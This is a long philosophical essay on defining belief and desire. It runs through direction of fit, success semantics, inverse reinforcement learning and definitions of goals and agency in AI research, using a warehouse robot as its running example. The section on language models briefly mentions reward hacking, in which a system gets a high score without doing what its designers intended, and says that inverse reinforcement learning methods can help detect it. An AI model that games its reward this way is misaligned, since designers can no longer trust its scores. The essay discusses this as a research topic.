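Gregory's definition also risks circularity. Many Humeans explain reasons for action by desires. On their view, Tom has a reason to go to the shop because he wants milk, so they can't also explain desires by reasons for action. And if a subjective reason is one that a person has in light of what she believes, the definition of desire uses the concept of belief. That is acceptable as long as belief isn't defined using desire.

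### States with both directions of fit

Humeans who adopt a normative account may find that it no longer supports their theory of motivation. *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010), in the *Croatian Journal of Philosophy*, agrees that Smith's introduced state works like a belief and makes his account circular. It recommends a normative reading as the way to save direction of fit, but warns that Kantians could accept this reading too. Kantians think that reason can move people to act without a separate desire, which Humeans deny.

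Law explains why a normative reading does not rule out besires, the supposed states that are both belief-like and desire-like. Suppose a man will receive a vast sum of money if he believes that pixies are marching along the nearest wall, and he manages to believe it. He ought to give up the belief because of the evidence and keep it because of the money, which is not a contradiction because these are different kinds of "ought". Law concludes that a single state could be subject to both the norms of evidence that govern beliefs and the moral and prudential norms that govern desires. This removes one argument against besires, but it does not provide an example of one, since the prize does not make the man want pixies to march.

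*A State of Besire* (2021) proposes hope as a real example. A novelist who has sold 20 copies of a self-published book hopes to win the Nobel Prize. His hope is groundless in a way that a mere desire for the prize would not be, and it will tend to vanish once the committee announces another winner. In these respects it resembles a belief. But hope also aims at its own fulfilment, like a desire, and it can survive strong evidence against it. If Brown's boss tells him that he won't get a raise, he will probably stop believing he'll get one, but may go on hoping until he sees his next pay cheque.

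Smith's definitions seem to make this impossible, because a state cannot both persist and disappear in response to the same perception. *A State of Besire* revises them so that a state is belief-like if it tends to disappear in the face of contrary evidence and desire-like if it tends to persist. Hope can then be both, since it persists when the contrary evidence is strong and disappears when it is conclusive. But the revised definitions are too generous, because Brown's belief about his raise would also survive weak evidence, such as a rumour in the canteen, and so would count as desire-like too. The revision also relies on "evidence", which Sobel and Copp think can affect a belief only if the believer thinks the evidence counts against it.

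Smith also argued that every apparent besire is really a belief combined with a desire. *A State of Besire* replies with the example of Vera and Alex, who each receive a lottery ticket. Both want to win and think it unlikely, but only Alex hopes to win. He keeps thinking about what he would buy and looks forward to the draw. The example shows that hope involves more than a belief and a desire about winning, but the extra part may just be Alex's habit of dwelling on the prize. Smith could also say that the novelist loses his hope because he stops believing he might win, which would explain the belief-like behaviour without a besire.

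According to Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 43* (2018), Gregory later proposed, in 2017, that to desire to do something is to believe that one has a normative reason to do it. This would avoid the circle if we could first explain belief without mentioning desire. But it would make desire a kind of belief, so Humeans could no longer say that the two are always separate states. It would also mean that a hungry magpie must have beliefs about reasons in order to want food.

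### Giving up the metaphor

Other philosophers accept Sobel and Copp's conclusion. *In a Fitter Direction* (Milliken 2008) argues that the metaphor of direction of fit misleads us into looking for a single fundamental contrast between belief and desire. Milliken thinks we are unlikely to find one, because the roles of the two states are too complex.

In "On the Very Idea of Direction of Fit" (2014), Frost says he thinks the idea is hopeless. If the two directions are one relation reversed, the same kind of norm should apply to both. Every belief ought to match the facts, but it isn't true that the facts ought to match every desire, since someone might want to commit a murder out of curiosity. Sometimes there is also nothing for the norm to apply to. Anscombe imagined a man who sets out to buy shark-fishing tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. He never starts to buy any, so there is no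 purchase to be correct or incorrect. But if he believes that a shop there sells it, his belief is false.

Frost finds that the states also differ in what they can be about. People can believe almost anything, but intentions are about things to do. If a theorist limits desire-like states to the holder's own actions, the two relations no longer match. If she lets them concern anything, including that 2 + 2 = 4, they lose the connection with action that made them interesting.

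Frost thinks a strange demand on the world underlies all this. Someone who can no longer get into last year's jeans might protest that they *ought* to fit her. Unless she is complaining about how the jeans were made, this is merely petulant, because jeans, unlike the person who acts, can't recognise a norm and adjust to it.

These objections are strong against anyone who uses the symmetry to show that there must be exactly two kinds of state, but weaker against someone who only wants to distinguish beliefs from desires. On Gregory's explicitly asymmetric account, for instance, beliefs are states that we have reason to change and desires are states that give us reasons.

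Frost's alternative compares beliefs with actions. A belief is correct if it is true, and an action is correct if the agent does what she has in mind to do. This comparison explains the two mistakes in Anscombe's story well. But we can't use it to define desire, because a desire that someone never tries to satisfy sets no standard for anything she does. The comparison also assumes that agents have things in mind to do. Frost would not mind this, because the dissertation argues that the mind is essentially normative and that attempts to reduce it to something else fail.

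Archer keeps the term but uses it for a difference in the inferences that attitudes allow. Someone who believes that the office door is shut, and that Professor Smith is away if it is shut, can validly infer that the professor is away, but someone who merely wants the door shut cannot. Assumptions and fantasies also allow such inferences. A fan pretending to be Harry Potter can validly infer, within the pretence, that Voldemort killed his parents. So Archer's test doesn't distinguish beliefs from assumptions and fantasies. It also relies on the idea that some attitudes can be true or false, which is what Sobel and Copp wanted an account to explain.

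Still, inference may be the most promising place to look for a descriptive difference. Believing that a condition holds leads to believing in its result, while wanting a result often leads to wanting a means to it. Someone who wants the draught to stop, and believes that it will stop if the door is shut, tends to want the door shut. A Ramsey sentence could include both patterns, which would help to break the symmetry that the clause about action left between the robot's two states. But the patterns involve states with contents such as "if the door is shut, the draught will stop", and we would still have to explain, without using belief or desire, how a state comes to have that content.

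### Success semantics

Success semantics explains the content of beliefs by the success of the actions they guide. *Success Semantics* (Shojaeenejad, 2017) traces the idea to Frank Ramsey and its first detailed version to two papers by J. T. Whyte, from 1990 and 1991. Whyte proposed that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it helps to cause will fulfil the desires behind them. If Nora walks to a shop because she wants bread, the condition is that the shop sells bread, it is open, she has enough money, and so on. This gives the combined content of all the beliefs she acts on. The content of any one of them is what is common to the success conditions of all the actions it could help to cause, in combination with different beliefs and desires.

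True beliefs don't guarantee success. A man may be right that his laptop is at home but be unable to use it because an electrical fault has ruined it. Whyte answered that people who act must also believe nothing will get in their way, so this man must have had a false belief. That seems doubtful, since we often try things without being sure they will work. Shojaeenejad prefers Bence Nanay's weaker idea that accurate beliefs make success more likely.

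The greater difficulty is that Whyte explains beliefs by the fulfilment of desires, so if we then explain desires by true beliefs, as Stalnaker does, the two definitions are circular. Shojaeenejad considers turning them into a Ramsey sentence, but argues that it would be too uninformative. We would learn only that there are two kinds of state, and that the actions they jointly cause give states of one kind a certain property when states of the other kind have a second property. We could not tell which property was truth and which was fulfilment.

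Whyte therefore looked for basic desires whose content he could explain without appealing to belief. He proposed that a basic desire is for whatever would make it go away. Since a disgusting video can also make hunger go away, he added that the desire must disappear in a way that reinforces the behaviour responsible, making the person more likely to repeat it. Someone who finds a restaurant that is open at midnight will tend to go back there when hungry, but people who lose their appetite watching a disgusting video don't start watching such videos whenever they want food.

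But false beliefs can make this test misidentify what someone wants. Suppose a woman wants to be richer and sends money to a fraudulent investment service. Rising numbers on her screen make the desire go away for a while and encourage her to send more, although she is getting poorer. By Whyte's test, she wanted the numbers to rise. A desire for chocolate raises the same problem, because a perfect imitation would make the desire go away and reinforce the behaviour just as well.

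Shojaeenejad's solution is to begin with desires for experiences, such as the *taste* of chocolate. An imitation that tastes exactly right really does fulfil this desire, and it does so whatever the person believes about the bar. The account can then proceed in levels, roughly as follows:

1. Nora has an immediate desire for the taste of chocolate, which we identify by what would make it go away and reinforce her behaviour.
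2. Another of her states combines with this desire to send her to the cupboard. Going there would make the taste more likely if there were chocolate in the cupboard, so that state is the belief that there is.
3. A third state combines with this belief to make her lock the cupboard. If the belief is true, locking it makes it more likely that the chocolate will still be there on Sunday, so the third state is a desire to keep the chocolate until then.
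4. A fourth state combines with the desire to keep the chocolate and makes her move it to a drawer. That would help if her brother had a key to the cupboard, so the fourth state is the belief that he has one.

We explain beliefs at each level by desires at the same level, and desires above the first level by beliefs one level below, so no definition leads back to itself. The first step doesn't need an introduced state, because a taste is already an experience and can end a desire without another state to represent the taste.

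This answers the charge of circularity, but it does not remove underdetermination. Locking the cupboard also makes it more likely that the key will wear out and that her brother will be annoyed. Looking at what Nora would do with other beliefs should rule out most of these results as things she desires, though perhaps not those she could never bring about separately. The order of explanation also implies that we can explain a child's desire for her mother only after explaining her desires for certain experiences, and it isn't obvious that desires for experiences come first.

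The method is also hard to apply to something that may have no experiences. The warehouse robot's flag goes down when the battery is charged, but the robot doesn't learn, so charging reinforces nothing and the flag fails Whyte's test for a basic desire. Suppose an engineer changes the robot so that it repeats whatever it did just before the flag went down. The flag might now pass the test, but a faulty sensor wrongly showing a full battery would also lower the flag and reinforce the robot's behaviour. Like the woman with the rising numbers, the robot would then count as pursuing the sensor reading, even if the engineer had built it to keep its battery charged.

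## Inferring an AI system's reward function from its behaviour

An engineer who doesn't know whether her robot pursues a charged battery or a particular sensor reading could watch what it does and try to infer its goal. Machine learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the engineer chooses a reward function, which scores the things a system might do, and the system learns by trial and error to get high scores. The inverse problem is to infer the reward function from the system's behaviour.

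Researchers usually describe both problems as a Markov decision process. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out its parts, which for the warehouse robot would be roughly these:

- The states are the situations the robot can be in, such as standing at the junction with the charger on the left.
- The actions are what it can do in each state, such as turning left.
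- The transition probabilities, p(s′ | s, a), give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s.
- The reward function, r(s, a), gives a number to each action in each state.
- The discount factor, β, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

A policy, π, specifies what the robot does in every state, or how likely it is to do each thing. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected value of

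r(s₀, a₀) + βr(s₁, a₁) + β²r(s₂, a₂) + ...

The inverse problem is useful because people can often demonstrate a task, such as scrambling an egg, when they can't write down a reward function for it. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn what travellers look for in a route, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. A route planner can work well without identifying which of several equivalent reward functions its users have, but the differences between those functions matter to someone who wants to know what an AI system is pursuing.

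### Many reward functions for one policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. There are always many, including one that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal because none earns any reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions silly. We can exclude the zero reward function by requiring the observed policy to do better than its alternatives.

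Other solutions are harder to exclude. Suppose r makes the robot's policy optimal. We can choose any number h(s) for each state and define

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + βE[h(s′)] − h(s)

where E[h(s′)] is the expected value of h in the next state. The robot now gets a bonus for entering a state with a high h and loses it again on leaving. Over a whole run the additions cancel, except for −h(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. The best policy under r is therefore also the best under r′. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that this ambiguity remains however much behaviour we observe in a single environment.

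Changing the environment can help distinguish r from r′. Rawat and Rust point out that the optimal behaviour under each may differ once the transition probabilities change, for example if someone installed a one-way gate in the left-hand aisle. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that observing an agent in sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity, apart from a constant added to every reward. Their result applies to agents that sometimes choose worse actions but choose better ones more often.

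So far I have treated the transition probabilities as known. But an agent plans using its own beliefs about these probabilities, which may be wrong. Rawat and Rust count the numbers we would have to infer from a policy if we didn't know the agent's beliefs, rewards or discount factor. For a robot with ten states and two actions, their formula gives 211 unknowns, but the policy supplies only 10 numbers.

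Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. This assumption would mislead the engineer whose robot has an out-of-date map. The robot turns left into an aisle that no longer contains the charger, and if she assumes it knows the charger is gone, she will conclude that it wants something else there. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel choices, warns more generally that when a model leaves out relevant states, the reward it learns may also reflect the traveller's beliefs or constraints.

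We can also fix the rewards and solve for the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, which assumes that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, Anderson and colleagues could infer how servers believed the direction of a serve affected their chances. The psychologists who kept their rats hungry could likewise study the rats' beliefs because they already knew what the rats wanted.

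### Planners that may be irrational

All of these methods assume that the agent chooses well, or at least that its mistakes are random. But people make systematic mistakes, and a robot may have faulty software. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer from behaviour if we don't assume any particular degree of rationality.

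Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner P. The planner is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. A planner and reward function are compatible with an observed policy π if P(R) = π. They assume the observer knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in states it never reaches, so further observation would add nothing.

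Even then, every reward function is compatible with the policy. For any R, we can choose the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the proof is trivial, but the result matters because it shows that behaviour determines only the combination of planner and reward.

Suppose the robot turns left at the junction, and the engineer thinks it gets a reward of 1 for turning towards the charger and 0 for turning away. At least three kinds of pair fit this behaviour.

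| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right | Turn chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Left |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Left |
| Ignores reward and turns left | Any number | Any number | Left |

In the first row, the robot wants to reach the charger and is good at finding it. In the second, it wants above all to avoid the charger, but plans so badly that it goes there every time. The third row describes the robot with the jammed wheel, whose reward function could be anything because it has no effect on the robot's behaviour.

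Adding a third corridor doesn't distinguish a robot that seeks the parcel from one that has an inverted map and avoids it. Suppose going straight on has a reward of 0.5 in the first row and therefore −0.5 in the second. The rational planner still picks left because 1 is the highest reward, and the anti-rational planner still picks left because −1 is the lowest. Reversing both the rewards and the planner's preference between them leaves the robot's choice unchanged in any warehouse, with any number of corridors.

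If the robot turns right when someone moves the charger, the new layout rules out the planner on the third row. But we can then replace that planner with one that ignores reward and always turns towards the charger. Whatever the behaviour, some planner that ignores reward will fit it.

An assistant that accepted the pair in the first row would clear the robot's path to the charger, while one that accepted the pair in the second would block it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function by which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could. Watching the robot can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with the robot's behaviour.

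### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the evidence, and it seems natural to do the same here. The idea that the robot hates the charger and plans as badly as possible sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

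On this measure, the anti-rational pair is almost as simple as the rational one. A programmer can turn the rational pair's program into the anti-rational pair's by putting one minus sign in front of the reward function and another in the planner. This adds only a few symbols, however complicated the original program was.

The planner that ignores reward also does well. Their argument runs as follows:

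1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can produce the policy by running the planner on the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. Anyone who has the policy can write "follow this policy whatever the reward" and add a reward function that is zero everywhere.
3. This adds very little to the policy, so the resulting pair is about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

The same reasoning applies if we interpret the agent as never making a mistake, by pairing a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the agent in fact does and 0 for everything else.

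Armstrong and Mindermann think the pair we would accept for a human being is more complex than these, because it has to contain a lot of detail about human error. For example, psychologists have found that people will offer more or less for goods after thinking of an irrelevant number, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. An acceptable planner would have to include the size of the effect in each case. This part of their argument is a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of an acceptable pair.

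The conjecture is less plausible for the robot. If the robot takes the shortest route to the charger in every layout, the shortest description of its policy may well be "find the shortest route to the charger and take it". That description is very close to a rational planner with the reward function the engineer had in mind, so simplicity does not count against her pair. But simplicity does not single out her pair either, because the planner that ignores reward can contain the same route-finding program, and the anti-rational pair differs from hers by only two minus signs.

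A defender of simplicity could choose a programming language in which the right pair has a very short name. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that such languages exist, but someone would need to know the right pair before designing one. They also find that measuring a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem.

Looking inside the agent is more promising. In their example, Alice is playing poker and holds a very strong hand that only one pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting as if he has that pair. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because his confident manner suggests that she will lose. These two possible reward functions are exact opposites, and calling is rational under both. If we could read the procedure in her head, we could see whether she estimated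 her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called because the estimate was high or low.

But we would need to know which part of the procedure was her estimate of her chance of winning. Armstrong and Mindermann note that reading her program would tell us this only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" is labelled accurately. The two engineers who disagreed about the robot's flag had the same problem.

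People can still work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong. They call these normative assumptions, which cannot be learned from observation alone. David Lewis's principle of charity is one such assumption, since it attributes our own basic values and way of learning to Karl. It would rule out a Karl who reliably does whatever he most wants to avoid, but it is much less clear what we may assume about a machine.

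### Solving for beliefs as well

Some researchers have added assumptions of this kind to their models and tried to infer beliefs and desires together. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) give the agent a utility for each of several restaurants and beliefs about which are open. The agent may also give in to temptation, because the model divides the utility of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd. A nearby doughnut can therefore outweigh a better lunch further away, even if the agent preferred the lunch when both were distant.

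In one of their examples, a man walks along the shortest path to a vegetarian café but turns off just before it and eats at a doughnut shop. He could have gone to a closer branch of the same shop if he had wanted doughnuts all along, and he should have kept walking if he wanted the café. Under the model, he preferred the café but didn't foresee that he would be tempted, unless his choices are very erratic. If we don't know what he believes, he may also have wanted doughnuts all along and not known that the closer branch was open.

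The model starts with a range of possible agents, calculates how likely each would be to take the observed path, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each combination of beliefs, utilities and biases. The results show that inferences about beliefs and desires depend on each other. In another example, an agent walks past a closed noodle shop. Its path is good evidence that it likes noodles if it was confident that the shop was open, but no evidence either way if it knew that the shop was closed.

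Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with the judgements of human volunteers. In one experiment, 71 people wrote explanations of an agent's path without knowing what the agent believed. The three most plausible kinds of explanation were the same for the people and the model, and explanations that mentioned false beliefs or simple preferences ranked above those that mentioned temptation. In another, 50 people saw an agent choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of the people judged that it did. The margin of error on the 54% was 7 points, so it is weak evidence that most people would make that judgement.

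The restaurant experiments also had no real diner whose tastes could be used to check the model. Evans and colleagues used human judgement as the standard, and they list finding a better one as a priority. Their model excludes the anti-rational planner from the start, because the model's agents range from choosing at random to choosing perfectly, and none prefers worse options.

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) studied how people infer beliefs and desires from behaviour. Their volunteers watched animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes visit his campus, which has two parking spots for them. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck from his office, but a building hides the other spot. He walks past the Korean truck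 and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

Viewers concluded that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had thought the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot, although no Mexican truck ever appears. He wouldn't have walked past the Korean truck unless he was hoping for something better, and he wouldn't have turned back if the Lebanese truck had been what he was hoping for.

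Baker and colleagues built a model that assumes the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs rationally on what he sees, and, given those beliefs, takes efficient routes to what he wants. They compared its predictions with the average ratings of 16 people across 73 animations. The table gives the correlations for the full model and three simpler ones.

| Model | Correlation with people's ratings of desires | Correlation with people's ratings of beliefs |
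|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs the student nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Simple cues from the student's movements | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The model without false beliefs (second row) is worse at predicting judgements about *desires* too. The rule based on movement (last row) gives some reason for caution, because it predicted belief judgements about as well as the full model did. But that rule had ten weights fitted to the data, and it was the worst of the four at predicting desire judgements.

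In a second experiment, 176 people knew which food the student preferred and had to work out from his path where the food carts were. The full model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the best of the simpler models.

The assumption about line of sight makes joint inference possible here. It gives the observer information about the student's beliefs that doesn't depend on what he wants, much as Robert Stalnaker's causal tie was supposed to. The model also has to assume that the student prefers to walk less, or he might have gone round the building for no reason, and that he is roughly rational. Baker and colleagues generated 78 animations but left five out of the analysis because the student's behaviour in them didn't fit the rationality assumption. This is reasonable in a study of how people interpret sensible behaviour, but it means that the high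 correlations are little guide to interpreting an agent whose planning is faulty. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people may assume others are rational even where they aren't.

### Wrong models and language models

More recent work has studied what happens when the model of the agent's planning is wrong. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the method still returns a well-defined reward function, but it need not be the agent's. The error is hard to notice because nothing in the calculation fails. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes the inference as highly brittle when the assumed planner is wrong. It proposes collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards are already known and using this to learn how to infer rewards from behaviour. This should work if the agent makes similar mistakes on other tasks. But we may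 not know the rewards for even the first set of tasks when an AI system's goals are in doubt.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an AI system's whole model of the world as unknown, including how it assigns rewards. The paper examines what range of actions the system might take in new conditions, given all the world models that fit its behaviour so far, without trying to identify the true one. If all of these models predict that the system will behave safely, an engineer may need no more than this, though she still won't know the system's goal.

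Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. Companies commonly train such models with a reward function learned from people's judgements about which answers are better. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) notes that this reward function is opaque and suggests using inverse reinforcement learning to study it. *IR³* (2026) uses a version of this method to detect reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers intended.

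The problem of beliefs is harder to see in a language model. If we treat the text so far as the state and the next word as the action, the transition is completely predictable, because the new text is just the old text with one more word. The model's possible errors about the world are then easy to overlook. Suppose it recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. It may represent the dose as safe, or it may be pursuing something other than the patient's health. An observer who includes only text in the state cannot account for the first possibility, and so will have to explain the bad advice by the reward function. Preference experiments on language models face a similar difficulty, since a choice between two options depends on what the model represents as the result of each.

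### Errors and the return of belief

Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour underdetermines the reward function, because far too many pairs of a planner P and a reward function R produce the same policy π. This is not a circularity problem, since we can check whether P(R) = π by running the planner on the reward function, without knowing what a belief or a desire is.

The usual fix is to add a model of the agent's errors, which brings belief back in because false belief is one of the main sources of error. Evans and colleagues model false belief explicitly. Including belief is no more circular than Lewis's method of defining mental states together, provided we can say what determines the agent's beliefs without mentioning its rewards. Baker and colleagues come close to this by basing the student's beliefs on what the student can see.

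Explaining a reward function in terms of error can still be circular. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an agent's irrationality by its regret, the difference between what it could have gained by its own reward function and what its policy gains. By that measure, the robot's left turn is an error if the robot wants the charger and the charger is on the right, but not if it wants the empty aisle. So if the engineer says that the robot's true reward function is the one it would maximise if it made no errors, and that an error is a choice that does badly by its true reward function, she has explained each by the other.

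To avoid this, she has to identify some errors without using the reward function. She could compare the robot's stored map with the warehouse and find that the map still shows the charger in its old place. That gives her a reason to treat the left turn as a mistake before she has decided what the robot wants. But this works only if she can explain, without appealing to what the robot wants, why the memory cells that store it count as a map.

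## Definitions of goals in AI research

The engineer needs a reason independent of what the robot wants to call some memory cells a map. Computer scientists have faced similar questions since at least the 1970s. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) asked when it is legitimate to say that a machine believes or wants something, and proposed a kind of definition that closely resembles a Ramsey sentence.

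### McCarthy's criteria for belief

An engineer who knows how a machine works can write down a predicate B(s, p), which is true when the machine in state s believes the sentence p. For the robot at the junction, she might say that B(s, "the charger is on the left") is true whenever cell 14 is at 1. This predicate works only for that robot. McCarthy thought that nobody could write a single predicate for all machines in all worlds, so he proposed a condition on the predicates themselves, β(W, M, B), which is true when B is a good way of ascribing beliefs to machine M in world W.

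*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* lists what makes B good, roughly as follows:

- The beliefs are as consistent as possible and include some of their own obvious consequences.
- They change in a reasonable way, so that new beliefs follow from old ones or arrive as observations or messages.
- Some of them have the form "It would be good if ..." and express goals, and the machine does what it believes will achieve those goals.
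- If the machine makes assertions, it believes them, unless it has a goal that involves lying.
- B ascribes no more beliefs than it needs to account for the machine's behaviour, so a stone gets none.

On this approach, a machine has beliefs if ∃B β(W, M, B), meaning that some predicate B meets the conditions β. The variable B takes the place of "believes", as in a Ramsey sentence. McCarthy also suggested that beliefs and goals may need to be treated together, which would give a sentence beginning "there are B and G such that".

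McCarthy's criteria seem to use the notion of belief, but mostly they don't need to. In "does what it believes will achieve its goals", we can read "believes" as the variable B. He explains an observation as a belief about the surroundings whose information comes in on the machine's input lines, and B can replace "belief" there too. The problem is his first gloss on "good", that B agrees with our own ideas of what the machine would believe. Taken alone, this would be circular, because it would define belief by our judgments about what the machine believes.

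McCarthy and Lewis differ over what to do when several candidates fit. In Lewis's strict version, the terms then refer to nothing. For McCarthy, a machine believes p if p counts as a belief under every reasonably good B. He expected few conflicts, and compared the task to solving a cryptogram, where people almost never find two different solutions unless the message is very short. The robot's left turn is like a very short message because it fits a robot that seeks the charger, one that seeks the parcel, and one that avoids the parcel but has an inverted map. These three share no belief about the junction, so by McCarthy's rule the robot believes nothing about it.

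A thermostat's goal can be interpreted in more than one way. McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. According to *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, it wants only to switch on the air conditioning when its thermometer reaches a certain reading, and has no desire about the room. If sunlight falls on the thermometer in a cool room, the air conditioning comes on under both interpretations. On McCarthy's interpretation, the thermostat is acting on a false belief that the room is too hot, whereas on the other it gets what it wants. McCarthy's preference for economy may favour the narrower goal, because it doesn't require a false belief.

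*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* defines an agent's desire for p as a disposition to take whatever actions it believes are likely to bring about p. This is the standard philosophical definition applied to machines, and it explicitly presupposes the concept of belief.

### Wanting as overcoming obstacles

People who discuss the risks of AI sometimes say that a system wants something "in the behaviourist sense". They mean that it keeps steering back towards some target whatever gets in its way, and they make no claim about its inner states. A chess program wants to win in this sense because it steers towards checkmate however its opponent moves.

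This definition doesn't mention belief either, but it includes too much if the system doesn't have to register the obstacle. A ball rolling into a valley would then have a goal, because it reaches the bottom from almost any starting point and goes around most of the rocks on the way, but nobody thinks it wants to be there.

Suppose we therefore require the system to register obstacles. When someone leaves a pallet in the left-hand aisle, the pallet must cause some state in the robot, and that state must cause the robot to change its route. This state resembles Sobel and Copp's introduced state. We are classifying the robot's goal by how the robot responds when another state arises, and we have to say what kind of state that is.

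Suppose a definition says that a robot has the goal of reaching its charger if it would change route when it has evidence that the aisle is blocked. If that evidence is a belief that the aisle is blocked, the definition already relies on belief. If it is only a camera reading that looks like a pallet, the robot may have good reason to ignore it. A robot that has learned that the floor is shiny might drive straight at a reflection of a pallet, as a driver might ignore an apparent puddle, and this would not show that the robot had stopped wanting to reach the charger.

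We could instead leave out the registering, put real obstacles in the robot's way on many occasions, and count how often it reaches the charger. To exclude the ball, we could require success against obstacles that would defeat anything unable to adjust its course. This definition avoids belief, but it measures competence together with wanting. A robot with an out-of-date map fails again and again, so by this definition it hardly counts as wanting the charger. Some people who use the definition would accept this, since they think wanting something in this sense is nearly the same ability as succeeding at long, difficult tasks. But it makes the definition a poor guide to what an incompetent system is trying to do.

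### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a formal version of Dennett's choice between describing a system mechanically and describing it by its beliefs and goals. They describe a device directly by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a system is an agent, given its behaviour:

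P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent)P(agent) / [P(behaviour | agent)P(agent) + P(behaviour | device)P(device)]

Orseau and colleagues applied it to an object moving around a small grid, but the robot is a simpler example. Suppose the warehouse has ten possible layouts, and the robot turns left or right in each. A device could have any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 mappings from layouts to turns. An agent has one of only two goals, to reach the charger or to avoid it. We treat all the mappings as equally likely for a device and both goals as equally likely for an agent, and start with even odds that the robot is a device or an agent.

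If the robot turns towards the charger in all ten layouts, only one of the 1,024 mappings predicts this, but one of the two goals does, so the probability that the robot is an agent is about 0.998. If a jammed wheel makes it turn left every time, and the charger is sometimes on the right, neither goal predicts its behaviour, so it must be a device. The agent description is more probable when a short list of goals predicts behaviour that would otherwise need a long list of rules.

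The result depends on the lists we start with. An observer who included "goes left" among the goals would have to reconsider the jammed wheel. We also make assumptions about belief when we work out what behaviour to expect from each goal. I assumed that a robot with the goal of reaching the charger turns towards it, which is true only if the robot represents the charger in the right place. With a wrong map it might turn away every time, and the result of the calculation would be that it was an agent avoiding the charger. An observer could add possible maps to the list, but she would then be inferring beliefs and goals together.

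### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The paper uses this definition to derive a method for finding agents from experimental data.

Let k describe how a robot's commands affect its movement, and let πₖ be the policy it has under k. Under this definition, the robot is an agent if πₖ differs from πₖ′ for some suitable change from k to k′. An engineer could test this by swapping two wires so that the command "left" makes the robot turn right. If the robot is an agent that seeks a charger, it should start sending "right" when the charger is on the left.

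A thermostat on its own does not adapt like this. It keeps a room warm only as long as the equipment around it stays the same. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines wiring a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, and the room gets even colder.

But the robot can't adapt to the swapped wires unless it gets some information about the swap. Somebody might tell it, as in some of the experiments that Levine describes, where researchers tell the agent which change they have made. Or it might find out for itself. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that answers questions about the weather and learns that its wind gauge has jammed. A capable system then stops repeating the gauge's reading of "no wind" and estimates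 the wind from its other measurements.

Both cases require introducing a new state in the system. If that state is a belief that the gauge has jammed, the test uses belief to identify agents. If the system only has to receive a message, it might have a goal but fail to adapt because it doesn't trust the message.

Retraining can avoid this problem. After swapping the wires, the engineer could let the robot learn again by trial and error, with a reward each time it reaches the charger. The training program makes commands that lead to reward more likely. No part of the program needs to represent the wires as swapped, and the engineer can describe the whole process in terms of numbers, commands and movements.

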